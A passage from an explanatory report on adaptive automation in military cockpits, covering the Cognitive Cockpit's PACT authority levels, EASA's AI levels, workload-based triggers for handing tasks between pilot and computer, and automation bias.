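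A pilot's consent is also a weaker safeguard if he does not understand the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, each with a conflict either between the goals in an air traffic control clearance or between the clearance and how the automation would carry it out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when they were short of time, and let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Level 3 would not have protected these pilots from conflicts they had not noticed.

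Even so, consent had some clear performance advantages over manual control and exception in an experiment that Ruff, Narayanan and Draper reported in 2002. The 12 participants looked after one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft that were searching for targets, with advice that was right either always or 95% of the time. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust were less consistent, and varied with the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the advice. Unlike a pilot dodging a missile, these operators could give the task their attention. The experiment therefore supports consent as the normal setting for a supervisor, but provides little evidence about tasks that must be finished in six seconds.

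### Talking to the computer

A contract works in flight only if the pilot knows what the computer is doing and can respond to it quickly. In two companion studies from 2001, Taylor, Abdi and colleagues analysed the information a pilot needs to control cockpit automation, and Dru-Drury, Farrell and Taylor examined voice control.

The PACT table distinguishes throughout between information the pilot gets before an action, which Taylor and colleagues call "feed-forward", and information he gets after it, which they call "feedback". A pilot at level 3 needs both, because he cannot authorise jamming without advice that it is time to jam, or plan his next move without knowing whether the jamming worked. At level 5, he needs neither as long as nothing goes wrong. The prototype presented this information on the pilot's helmet display, on the screens in front of him, and in spoken messages that could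 seem to come from a particular direction.

Speech lets a pilot answer while his hands are on the controls. In the demonstration mission, the pilot asked for "More info route A" and told the computer to put details of another route on "Head down 3", one of the cockpit screens. When the computer changed several levels at once, he said "More information PACT change" and got the reason. Finding that explanation in a menu would have taken him much longer, and a pilot who can't find out why a level has changed is likely to stop trusting the rules that changed it.

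But the vocabulary was ambiguous, because the pilot said "Acknowledged" both to show that he had heard a missile warning and to accept the computer's advice to check his altitude. This did no harm, because the computer was only advising him. At level 3, where acceptance sets off an action, a computer that treated an acknowledgement as approval would act without the pilot's consent. Separate words for hearing and approving would be an easy remedy, provided that pilots stuck to them under stress.

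### Calling a play

PACT sets who may act on a task, but not how the pilot explains what he wants done. The Cognitive Cockpit's designers wanted him to be able to brief the computer as he would a skilled crew member, by giving it a goal, part of a plan, or a limit to respect. This required the pilot and computer to share a description of the tasks and how they fit together. The idea came from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Christopher Miller, who had worked on that programme, also wrote with Bonner and Taylor about the British interface.

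Miller later developed the idea with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), they compare it to a sports team's playbook. A captain calls a play by name, and the players, who have all practised it, know their parts and adjust the details as they go. Similarly, an operator picks a play from a library he shares with the computer. He can leave everything else to the computer, or fix some steps, rule others out and state his priorities. The computer fills in the rest and warns him if his instructions cannot work.

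For example, a pilot short of fuel might ask only for a route to a safe airfield. He could also name the airfield, forbid any route that crosses a missile zone, or dictate every turn. The more he leaves open, the less work he has, and the less he can predict what the computer will do. Miller and Parasuraman do not think a designer can remove this trade-off, so they let the operator change the balance from moment to moment.

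Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots* (2005). Participants commanded up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call automatic plays, steer individual robots from point to point, or in some conditions do both.

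In the first of three experiments, the playbook interface helped people win more often and finish faster when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they had both plays and manual steering, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a command went to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

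That last result is the most relevant to a cockpit. Choosing how to delegate is itself a task, and people looking after eight robots may have had no attention left for it. A fighter pilot under attack could easily be in the same position. The experiments used a game with a handful of simple plays, so they cannot show how a pilot would manage a realistic library of them. But they suggest that he should make most of his choices before he gets busy, as he does with a PACT contract. He could also combine the two methods. Taylor and colleagues allowed for tasks grouped into scripts or plays, so a pilot could call a play and have its parts run at levels he had already agreed.

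### What a single number leaves out

Many researchers now doubt that numbered levels are a good way to describe automation. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that levels focused designers on the computer instead of on how people and computers work together. It recommended that the department stop using them. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) included the belief that levels are useful among *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, arguing that a scale treats differences in kind as differences in amount.

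The critics can find good examples in PACT. Level 4 with two seconds to object is hardly different from level 5, because few pilots could hear the announcement, judge it and respond in time, while a full minute to object brings it much closer to level 3. The scope of the task also matters. "Release one bundle of chaff" and "defend the aircraft" could both be set to level 4, but with the second the pilot hands over a whole series of decisions. The level number also doesn't indicate how good the advice is, or whether the pilot has enough information to check it.

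One reply is that a PACT level is shorthand for terms the pilot already knows. The designers attached each level to a particular task and put the conditions in the contract, which together avoid the worst fault of a single rating for a whole aircraft. The pilot has no time to read the terms in flight, but can take in "chaff five to four" at a glance. This is a reasonable defence of levels as cockpit labels, but it does not help an engineer or an official compare two systems by their numbers.

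Another reply comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people generally performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed and tended to have less situation awareness. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. If this is right, the order of the levels is informative, and the move from analysis to recommendation deserves as much care as the move from consent to exception.

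But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this pattern among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). They think results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to experts doing complicated jobs. A combat pilot resembles a nuclear operator in training and experience but has far less time, so neither set of results is conclusive for a cockpit. It seems safest to treat a level as a summary of who may decide and who may act. The designer still has to specify the scope of the task, the time allowed to answer and the information that comes with the request.

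### The European agency's levels

The US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes in its safety framework for aircraft automation that some organisations rank automation by level, while others prefer to break it down by function. The FAA's own terms build on both approaches and separate what the automation does from what that means for the pilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by their level of authority and treats their effect on safety as an additional criterion, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA regulates civil aviation, so its scheme does not govern combat aircraft, but it partly overlaps with PACT. The table combines the overview that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific regulators with the finer divisions in EASA's March 2024 concept paper. The last column gives an approximate comparison with PACT.

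| EASA level | Who decides and who acts | Nearest PACT levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Information automation | The system gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | None |
| 1A and 1B, Assistance | The system supports the person, who makes every decision and carries out every action | 1 and 2 |
| 2A, Cooperation | The system can choose and carry out actions; the person oversees it and can override any of them | 3 and 4, and 5 while the pilot watches and can interrupt |
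| 2B, Collaboration | As 2A, but the system also shares its view of the situation and helps to redivide tasks as they arise | None, though contracts also change the division of tasks |
| 3A, Advanced automation with a person | The system has full authority; the person can override it only where safety requires | None |
| 3B, Advanced automation without a person | The system decides and acts unsupervised | None |

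The agency gives an example for each of the middle levels. A 2A assistant might configure an aircraft automatically for landing after the pilot has decided on the approach. A 2B system might act as a "virtual co-pilot" for a reduced crew and discuss a change of plan in ordinary language. At 3A, an operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert.

EASA's level 2A covers both action by consent and action by exception, so its scale does not separate a computer that waits for the pilot's approval from one that acts unless the pilot objects. A designer of a fighter cockpit would regard the choice between them as one of the most important. EASA's main division comes higher on the scale, where the person can no longer override everything. This suits a regulator, which wants to know who is accountable and how much evidence to demand before approving a system,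 whereas a pilot can change a PACT level in the middle of a flight. Under EASA's guidance, the person remains accountable at levels 1 and 2, but level 3 will require new thinking about accountability.

A person with the right to override a system may not be able to do so in practice. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. Its 2024 guidance also limited machine learning, at first, to components below the two highest grades of safety criticality.

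The aviation rules for these levels are not yet final. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers operations where the person is at a distance or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

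## How the system decides when to change who does what

To apply a PACT contract in flight, the computer has to detect when the agreed conditions for changing a level are met. It can easily count the remaining chaff, but a condition such as "the pilot is overloaded" requires a judgement about a person. The Cognitive Cockpit divided this work among three pieces of software, and its designers wrote a single-mission scenario to show how the three would work together.

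### Three modules and one decision

The Situation Assessment Support System monitors the aircraft and its surroundings and recommends actions. Its expert knowledge covers mission progress, the health of the aircraft's systems, attack, and defence and re-routing.

The Cognition Monitor estimates how well the pilot is coping. It combines four kinds of information:

- body signals, including heart rate, breathing and the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp
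- behaviour, such as where he is looking and how he is moving the controls
- his own ratings of how hard he finds particular tasks
- circumstances, such as height, threats and acceleration

From these it estimates the load on his sight, hearing, speech and hands, as well as his alertness and stress.

The Tasking Interface Manager keeps a list of the tasks in the mission plan that are pending, active or complete. It compares this list with the output of the other two modules and changes PACT levels within the contracts.

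The system uses all three components when it decides to warn the pilot about his height. He has survived two missiles, his fuel is leaking, and he has just accepted advice to climb to 20,000 feet and turn onto a heading of 200 degrees. The situation assessor detects that the aircraft is losing height instead. The Cognition Monitor detects signs of stress, a gaze fixed on the route display, and a heavy load on his visual and spatial thinking. The Tasking Interface Manager detects that he has not begun the climb or the turn, and has not responded to earlier advice about dropping his external fuel tanks.

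Together, these findings suggest spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. When an aircraft accelerates with its nose down, for example, the forces on the pilot's inner ear can make him feel that he is flying level. Looking outside would correct the illusion, but this pilot is looking at a map. Each finding alone has an innocent explanation, since a pilot may descend on purpose to hide from a radar, look at a map to choose a route, or ignore advice because he disagrees with it.

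The Tasking Interface Manager then applies the contracts. It raises the flight control system from level 1 to level 2, which lets the computer give advice unasked, and a voice tells the pilot to check his altitude. It raises the ground-collision system from level 2 to level 3 and tells him to check his flight plan. He rechecks the route, climbs and turns, and the computer infers that he is now following the plan.

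Taylor and colleagues do not give a formula for weighing the three modules' findings against each other. They also made their example easier than it could have been, because the pilot is visibly stressed and the Cognition Monitor has signs of stress to detect. They consider disorientation most dangerous when the pilot is unaware of it, and they expect such a pilot to have relaxed brain and heart signals. The system would then have to rely mainly on the aircraft's movements for evidence.

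### What the test pilot flew, and what came later

The table lists the main level changes in the order of the story, with some settings that stayed the same.

| Event | Tasks and PACT levels | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile radar appears | Chaff drops from 5 to 4 | Less than 30% of the chaff is left | Flown in the simulator |
| A second radar locks on | Jamming is at 4, having been at 3 for the first radar | None given | Flown in the simulator |
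| Fuel leaks | System checks run at 5 and re-routing at 2 | The pilot chose the re-routing level before the flight | Flown in the simulator |
| The aircraft loses height | Flight control rises from 1 to 2, and ground-collision avoidance from 2 to 3 | Possible disorientation | Added on paper |
| The new route crosses another missile zone | Electronic countermeasures and flares rise from 3 to 4 | Reduced pilot capacity | Unclear |
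| The same stretch of the route | Evasive manoeuvres drop from 3 to 2 | Shortage of fuel | Unclear |

In the March 2001 demonstration, Squadron Leader O'Dell flew the missile attacks, the fuel loss and the re-routing. Taylor and colleagues added the disorientation for their 2002 paper. Their summary suggests that the original story already ended with the computer judging that the pilot's capacity had fallen and changing the defensive levels, but they do not make clear whether O'Dell flew that part.

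The last row is surprising because the computer gives the pilot more to do just after estimating that he can do less. The likely reason is that a hard turn uses fuel he needs to reach the airfield, so the computer should not start one by itself. A system based only on the pilot's workload would have raised the level of every task.

Taylor and colleagues also sketched "possible procedures" for pilots who know they are disoriented. In the worst case, these end with an automatic recovery of the aircraft. The procedures lower the level for electronic countermeasures from 3 to 2, but a table in the same paper raises the defensive systems to 4. A run in the simulator would probably have exposed the contradiction. The engineers had also not yet collected the expert advice that the situation assessor would need on what an aircraft should do in combat when its pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

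QinetiQ, the company that took over most of the project's team, ran a larger test in its Cognitive Cockpit simulator. According to Aviation Today, six pilots flew six ground-attack missions in which the computer took on more of the work as their mental load rose. Blair Dickson, the team's principal investigator, said this seemed to improve survivability, but the team would need more trials to confirm it.

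### What can trigger a change

Designers have five main kinds of evidence to choose from, and each has a blind spot.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A radar locks on to the aircraft | A pilot who is struggling although nothing unusual has happened, or coping well although something has |
| Measured performance | The aircraft drifts from its planned height | Trouble that has not yet affected the flying, and the difference between a mistake and a change of plan |
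| Body signals | Brain activity suggests a high load | A calm pilot who is mistaken, and the difference between useful concentration and overload |
| A model of the pilot | Software predicts that three simultaneous tasks are too many | This pilot's skill and tiredness, and anything the modeller left out |
| The pilot's request | He presses a switch | A problem he has not noticed or has no time to report |

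Events are the easiest triggers for a pilot to learn and for an engineer to test. They can also be quite subtle. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling Improved Performance through a Closed-Loop Adaptive System Driven by Real-Time Assessment*, mention an earlier system that used the projected time until impact. They also distinguish between taking a whole task away from someone and simplifying part of it. A trigger too unreliable to justify taking over a task may still be reliable enough for decluttering a display.

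Performance is closer to what matters, since the purpose of helping is to keep the mission going. But someone who supervises automation does very little that a computer can measure. This is the main argument for using body signals, and Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) note in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* that these can be recorded continuously with little intrusion. The argument is weaker in a fast jet, where the pilot is constantly doing something. Aviation Today describes a cheaper alternative that needs no brain or heart sensors. Software compares how fast a pilot works through a set of tasks with the ideal speed, and alerts him to what he still has to do.

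Body signals are probably most useful for detecting abnormal states, such as drowsiness or loss of consciousness. The computer can estimate ordinary workload reasonably well from the list of active tasks.

### Experiments on timing

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether giving people a task back for a while would make them better at monitoring the automation afterwards. Participants did three 30-minute sessions of a flight task like the one in the 1999 altitude-hold experiment, again watching an automatic engine system for failures. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures took it over. For the control group, the engine task stayed automatic throughout.

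All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups with adaptive allocation caught significantly more. This happened whether the manual work was set by a fixed timetable or triggered by performance, so the manual work itself may have mattered more than the method of choosing who got it and when. The computer in this experiment also gave people more to do, which a system that responds only to overload would not do.

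Researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University used brain activity to decide when to switch. The starting point was a loop built by Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*. Their computer changed the mix of manual and automatic tasks according to an index of how engaged the person was. The best of the indices they tried was

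engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power).

Power here means the strength of the EEG signal in a frequency band. Beta waves are faster and tend to increase when a person is alert, while the slower alpha and theta waves tend to increase when the person is relaxed or drowsy. If beta power is 6 units and the other two add up to 12, the index is 0.5. If beta rises to 8 and the other two fall to a total of 10, the index is 0.8.

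Under negative feedback, the computer gave the person more manual work when the index fell and less when it rose. Under positive feedback, it did the opposite. An index that measured engagement should stabilise under negative feedback and become unstable under positive feedback, and Pope and colleagues used this test to choose among the indices. The test shows that the index responds to how much a person has to do, but not that the person does it any better.

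Prinzel and colleagues tested performance directly, and controlled for the possibility that frequent switching might help whatever its timing. They divided 36 people into three groups. Everyone tracked a moving target, and the computer sometimes took over the tracking. In the adaptive group, each person's own EEG determined the switches. Each person in the "yoked" group received the same sequence of switches as someone in the adaptive group, so the sequence did not depend on their own brain activity. The third group received random sequences.

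The adaptive group tracked more accurately and reported a lower workload than either of the other groups. Their brains also responded more strongly to sounds in a simultaneous listening task, which suggests they had more attention to spare. This is good evidence that brain signals can improve the timing of a change, at least when someone can drop a task and pick it up again with almost no effort. A pilot who resumes a half-finished evasive manoeuvre has more to catch up on. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that switching helped only when workload was very low or very high, and made performance worse in between.

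Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried a more realistic task, which they described at the *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004). Five trained volunteers each supervised four simulated unmanned combat aircraft. They searched radar images for targets, marked six for bombing in each image, and gave the release command before the aircraft reached its release point. They also dealt with faults in the aircraft.

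A neural network for each person learned to tell from his EEG, heart signals and eye movements whether he was doing an easy or a difficult version of the task. It produced a new estimate every second from the last five seconds of data. When it estimated that his workload was high, the computer slowed down the aircraft whose images he was studying. In the two comparison conditions, the computer either never helped or helped at random times for the same total time.

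| Difficult version of the task | Help when load was high | No help | Help at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct targets, out of 6 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Aim points placed, out of 6 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Average missed weapon releases | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Help given at random times was no better than no help for finding targets, so the benefit came from the timing and not just the extra time. But the experiment had only five participants. Wilson and Russell describe a 50% improvement in completing weapon assignments on time, but missed releases fell by about a third, judging by the rounded averages. The differences in reported workload were not quite statistically significant.

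A bigger problem with using the result to justify brain sensors is that the networks learned to recognise the difficult version of the task, and the computer already had that information because it was presenting the task. A simple event trigger, such as "slow down when the image contains many distracting objects", might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include one. Slowing down also had no penalty in this simulation, whereas a real aircraft that slowed down would spend longer within range of enemy missiles.

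Using body signals as a trigger can also lead to more errors. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, tested two triggers, heart rate and performance, and two responses, full reallocation of a task and partial changes. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but combining heart rate with partial changes led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other. A designer therefore has to choose the trigger and the computer's response together.

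American military researchers reported much larger benefits. *The Cognitive Cockpit* (Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues, 2005) reports that teams funded by DARPA increased "working memory" by 642% for an operator of a missile control station and "executive function" by 241% for an operator of unmanned aircraft. These figures more likely describe performance on tasks that the computer had made easier than a sevenfold growth in anyone's memory. The paper does not give the number of participants or the size of the errors.

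### From one person to another, and from simulator to aircraft

Kollmorgen and colleagues report that when the US Navy adapted the British simulator for its own use, it replaced the Cognition Monitor's sensor system because the hardware could no longer be supported and training the system for each individual was too complicated. The replacement was a later version of the Air Force laboratory's workload monitor, which also had to learn from examples of a pilot's signals. Wilson and Russell had needed a separate network for each of their five volunteers, and even then the networks were right only just over 70% of the time.

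Individual differences remain a problem when classifying workload from the EEG. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a compact model for this task, notes that the relevant brain patterns vary between people, tasks and experimental settings. The simplest test is to train the model on some recordings and test it on others from the same people. This can make the model look better than it is, because it may learn how a particular person's brain behaves rather than what a high load looks like in general.

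Newer work uses harder tests. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) examines which areas of the scalp are most informative and whether their ranking holds when the model is tested on new people. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) describes a test in which the model never saw the test participant during training. The researchers used five people who had each completed 90 trials, and rotated them through 20 combinations of one person for testing and another for tuning the model. The rotation makes good use of the data, but the results still come from only five people.

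Neither of these is a study of pilots. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) applies the approach to flight training. Training is a sensible place to start, because a wrong estimate there only makes an exercise too easy or too hard.

These studies do not show whether a model trained in a simulator would work in a combat aircraft. Kollmorgen and colleagues note that the workload monitor needed filters to remove blinks and large head movements in every setting where its developers tested it. A pilot in a tight turn moves his head, tenses his muscles and breathes hard, and his heart rate rises with the physical strain as well as the mental load. Richard Edwards, who managed related work at Boeing, told Aviation Today that applying laboratory results to complicated real tasks was a "leap of faith". The 2025 and 2026 studies offer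 better ways to test whether a model trained on some people works on others, but they do not resolve the doubt about flight.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Even a good estimate of workload fluctuates. Suppose the Cognition Monitor scores the pilot's workload from 0 to 1, and the computer helps whenever the score is above 0.8. If the scores over four seconds are 0.79, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.82, the computer starts helping, stops and starts again. Each time, the pilot has to work out whether the task is his.

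Better sensors would not completely solve this, because the computer's help changes the score. Suppose a pilot scores 0.85 without help. The computer takes over jamming and his score falls to 0.70, so the computer gives jamming back. His score returns to 0.85, and the cycle repeats until the attack ends.

The usual remedy is two thresholds. If the computer starts helping above 0.8 and stops only below 0.6, the pilot's score of 0.70 falls between the two, so the computer keeps helping. When the attack ends and his score drops to 0.5, he gets the task back. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a heating thermostat uses it to avoid switching the boiler on and off every few seconds.

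The gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the drop in the score when the computer helps. If the score fell from 0.85 to 0.55 when the computer took over jamming, the cycle would start again. The designer could widen the gap, make the computer keep a task for a minimum time, or have it estimate what the pilot's load would be without help. Lagu's second experiment suggests that cycling is a real concern, as it found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes.

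Thresholds and averaging make the system more stable but slower. Wilson and Russell's five-second window is reasonable for an operator studying radar images for several minutes. An event trigger is much better for a pilot who learns of a missile six seconds before impact, because most of that time could pass before the average clearly changed.

The system also needs criteria for handing tasks back to the pilot. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that too little work can be as harmful as too much, because attention slips and people lose track of the situation. A computer that takes over tasks readily but rarely returns them could avoid switching them back and forth, but it could also leave the pilot bored and with little idea of what is going on.

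### When a change is worth the interruption

Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6 need some justification. A reasonable rule is that control should pass to the computer when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the interruption. Let *q* be the probability that the pilot needs help, *G* the gain from helping if he does, and *H* the harm from taking over if he does not. Let *C* be the cost of the change itself, including the attention he spends on noticing and understanding it. The computer should then step in if

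*qG* − (1 − *q*)*H* > *C*.

Suppose *G* is 3 units, *H* is 7 and *C* is 1. The rule becomes 3*q* − 7(1 − *q*) > 1, so the computer should step in when *q* is above 0.8. Giving the task back is another interruption, so *C* applies again. The computer should give it back only when continuing to help is worse than not helping by more than 1 unit. This means 3*q* − 7(1 − *q*) < −1, so *q* must be below 0.6.

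There are two thresholds because changing who does a task takes effort. If it took none, both would be at 0.7, and switching back and forth would do no harm. In practice, taking a task back often takes a pilot more effort than giving it up, because he has to find out what the computer has done. In that case the lower threshold should be lower still.

Different tasks need different thresholds. If the aircraft may be about to hit the ground, the gain from helping might be 100 units instead of 3. With the other figures unchanged, the computer should then step in even when *q* is only about 0.075. Contracts for individual tasks can set these different thresholds, which is not possible with a single measure of workload for the whole cockpit.

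The rule also shows how much the computer's accuracy matters. Suppose a monitor correctly identifies 70% of overloaded moments and 70% of normal ones, and the pilot is overloaded 10% of the time. In every 100 moments, it correctly signals overload 7 times and wrongly signals it 27 times. After a single signal, the probability that the pilot is overloaded is 7/34, or about 0.21, which is far below 0.8. Several signals in a row would raise the probability, but by less if they came from overlapping stretches of the same data.

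A designer can lower *H* and *C* by making smaller changes. In the story, the computer first responds to the loss of height by prompting the pilot to check his altitude. If the prompt is unnecessary, he loses a second or two, whereas an unnecessary automatic climb could expose him to a missile. But the computer also displays five level changes in quick succession to a pilot whose capacity it has just assessed as reduced. By this rule, it should have delayed the less urgent ones.

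The harm done by a change can vary from one second to the next, since an interruption matters little in level flight but a great deal during an evasive turn. The rule is most useful before the flight, when a pilot or designer can consider, for each contract, how bad it would be to make an unnecessary change or to miss a necessary one.

### Who should start the change

William Rouse argued in 1988 (quoted by Prinzel and colleagues) that the computer would probably have to start the change in who does what, because the pilots who most need help may be the least able to ask for it. Riley's experiments with the computer game also suggest that overloaded pilots may not hand over work even when they can.

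Aviation Today notes, however, that if pilots decide when tasks change hands, the automation at least cannot intrude on them at the wrong moment. Taylor and colleagues add that a pilot may misunderstand which mode the computer is in, besides the familiar risks of over-reliance, fading skills and slow recovery of control. They conclude that it is probably always better to support a pilot who can still respond than to replace him, even temporarily.

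In some designs, the computer detects a need and the pilot approves the response. The US Navy's version of the cockpit required the pilot's approval for every action. In its trial, up to eight people were each to fly eight simulated missions in support of ground troops, half of them with help from the computer. Aviation Today reported that targeting had improved by 200% before the trial was complete. The computer offered help at random times, so the trial tested whether the help was useful, not whether the computer could identify when to give it.

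*Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (2018) goes further towards joint control. It proposes that an airliner's crew and automation assess the risks together and agree on who does what. The crew can override the system's decisions except in certain critical situations, such as incapacitation. The paper also describes two rounds of simulator evaluation, with eight and twelve participants. These relied on interviews, observation and questionnaires, so they are better evidence of participants' opinions than of any effect on safety.

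The controlled experiments don't show whether a computer times these changes better than a pilot would, either. Prinzel and colleagues compared well-timed changes with copied and random ones, and Wilson and Russell compared well-timed help with random help and no help. Neither experiment had a group who could call for help whenever they wanted it, so a computer that does better than a random schedule may still do worse than a trained pilot with a switch.

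Until someone makes that comparison, the harm a mistake could do is a better guide to who should start a change than a general preference for the pilot or the computer. The computer can safely start a change that adds a warning or an offer, because the pilot can ignore it. Taking a task away from the pilot requires much stronger evidence, and he should normally start that change himself or agree to the exact conditions beforehand. The exception is when the pilot cannot respond at all, which a computer can detect more reliably than it can measure how busy he is.

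## How reliability and salience affect a pilot's use of advice

A pilot may follow a computer's advice when it is wrong, even though he can ignore it, so a computer that only gives advice may not be much safer than one that acts. Suppose a pilot is short of fuel and the computer recommends route A, but its map omits a missile battery that his radar warning receiver has already picked up. Without the recommendation, he would have had to compare the routes himself and might well have remembered the battery.

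Psychologists call it an error of commission when a pilot acts on wrong advice although other information contradicts it. In an error of omission, he overlooks a problem because the computer did not report it. Behind both errors is a tendency to use a computer's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research, named this tendency automation bias. Complacency is a closely related problem, in which people monitor an automatic system too little because it usually works. Pilots can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real alarm after a week of false ones.

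Whether a pilot follows advice depends partly on its reliability, meaning how often it is right, and partly on its salience, meaning how strongly it demands attention. Robert Taylor and Rosie Dru-Drury of the Cognitive Cockpit project studied how both affect the way people assess a situation from a map. Their experiment appeared in Harris's *Engineering Psychology and Cognitive Ergonomics Volume 5* (2001). Taylor and colleagues cited it a year later when discussing the project's method of grading messages by strength, but reported none of its results, so their paper does not show how far the findings support the method.

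Reliability and salience need to be considered together, because the benefit of making advice more salient depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a computer makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a busy pilot follows half of them without being able to tell right from wrong. He follows 40 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. If more salient messages lead him to follow 90% of them, he follows 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The increase of 32 right and 8 wrong is worthwhile unless following a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as following a right one does good. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right, he would follow 38 more right ones and only 2 more wrong ones, and the change would be worthwhile unless the harm from a wrong one were more than 19 times the good from a right one.

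### Five strengths of message

The Cognitive Cockpit graded the salience of its messages to the pilot on a five-step scale, where 1 is the strongest. The PACT levels run in the opposite direction, with a higher number giving the computer more to do.

| Step | Name | How the designers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compelling | An approaching missile the pilot has not noticed; "Pull up, pull up"; "Brace, brace" before an automatic recovery |
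| 2 | Directing | Something to do or check soon, such as "Option jam", "Check altitude" or a warning of low fuel |
| 3 | Influencing | Making the pilot aware of something less urgent, such as the computer's estimate that his capacity has fallen |
| 4 | Hinting | A gentler prompt for a pilot who may not have noticed a drift in height or direction |
| 5 | Background | Information that should not interrupt him |

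The mission timelines put steps 3 to 5 in a single row, which includes the details of the new routes and the notices that PACT levels had changed. They give no separate example of a background message, so the description of step 5 is based on its name.

A message's salience is separate from the computer's authority. In the demonstration mission, messages about jamming, turning and chaff followed the first radar warning. They came at three different PACT levels, but all at salience step 2. That was reasonable because all three were urgent, but the pilot could not tell from a message's salience what would happen if he did nothing.

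The designers had good reason to worry about pilots' attention. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force accidents from 1991 to 2000 in which spatial disorientation accounted for 20.2% of the most serious accidents and 60 deaths. The most frequent contributing factor was how the pilots managed their attention. A hint on a cockpit screen would be useless to the pilot preoccupied with his chaff dispenser, so the computer repeats "Missile left, unknown" at step 1 until he acknowledges it.

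Pilots may not notice even a loud alarm. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, had 28 pilots land a simulated aircraft while judging whether the wind made it safe to continue. During one approach an alarm sounded because the landing gear was not down, and about two in five of the pilots neither reported it nor reacted to it properly. A louder alarm would probably not have helped much, because these pilots were fully occupied with another problem.

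Taylor and colleagues allowed for this to some extent by distinguishing messages that join the pilot's train of thought from those that divert or break it. *Mitigation of Conflicts With Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) tested a way of deliberately breaking an operator's train of thought. People controlling a ground robot became absorbed in identifying a target while its battery ran low and it turned for home by itself. Many of them fought the automation without understanding why it had taken over. The experimenters helped by briefly replacing the picture an operator was staring at with a short explanation. This is an effective way to reach someone who is missing the point, but it would badly disrupt a pilot who is already looking at the right display.

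Weak messages are easier to miss, so when a pilot does not answer one, the computer cannot tell whether he missed it or disagreed. The pilot never answered the advice to drop the external fuel tanks, which came at one of the lower three steps. If he missed it, the computer should make it stronger, but if he disagreed, a stronger message would only annoy him. A quick way to reject advice, such as a spoken "no", would let the computer distinguish the two cases.

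Strong cues also draw attention away from other objects. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), soldiers looked for military targets in a simulated landscape while a helmet display pointed to some of them. The cues helped the soldiers find those targets but made them less likely to notice an unexpected and much more important object, a nuclear device, in the same scene. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) varied the reliability of the cues for 16 military personnel who were searching for camouflaged targets while matching terrain. Cueing again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. A correct cue can therefore do harm if something more important is nearby.

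Salience is also relative, so a designer gains nothing by making every message compelling. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant received hundreds of alarms and warnings in a very short time. They coped by concentrating on a few explanations, all of them wrong, and ignored some information that did not fit.

### Why people stop checking

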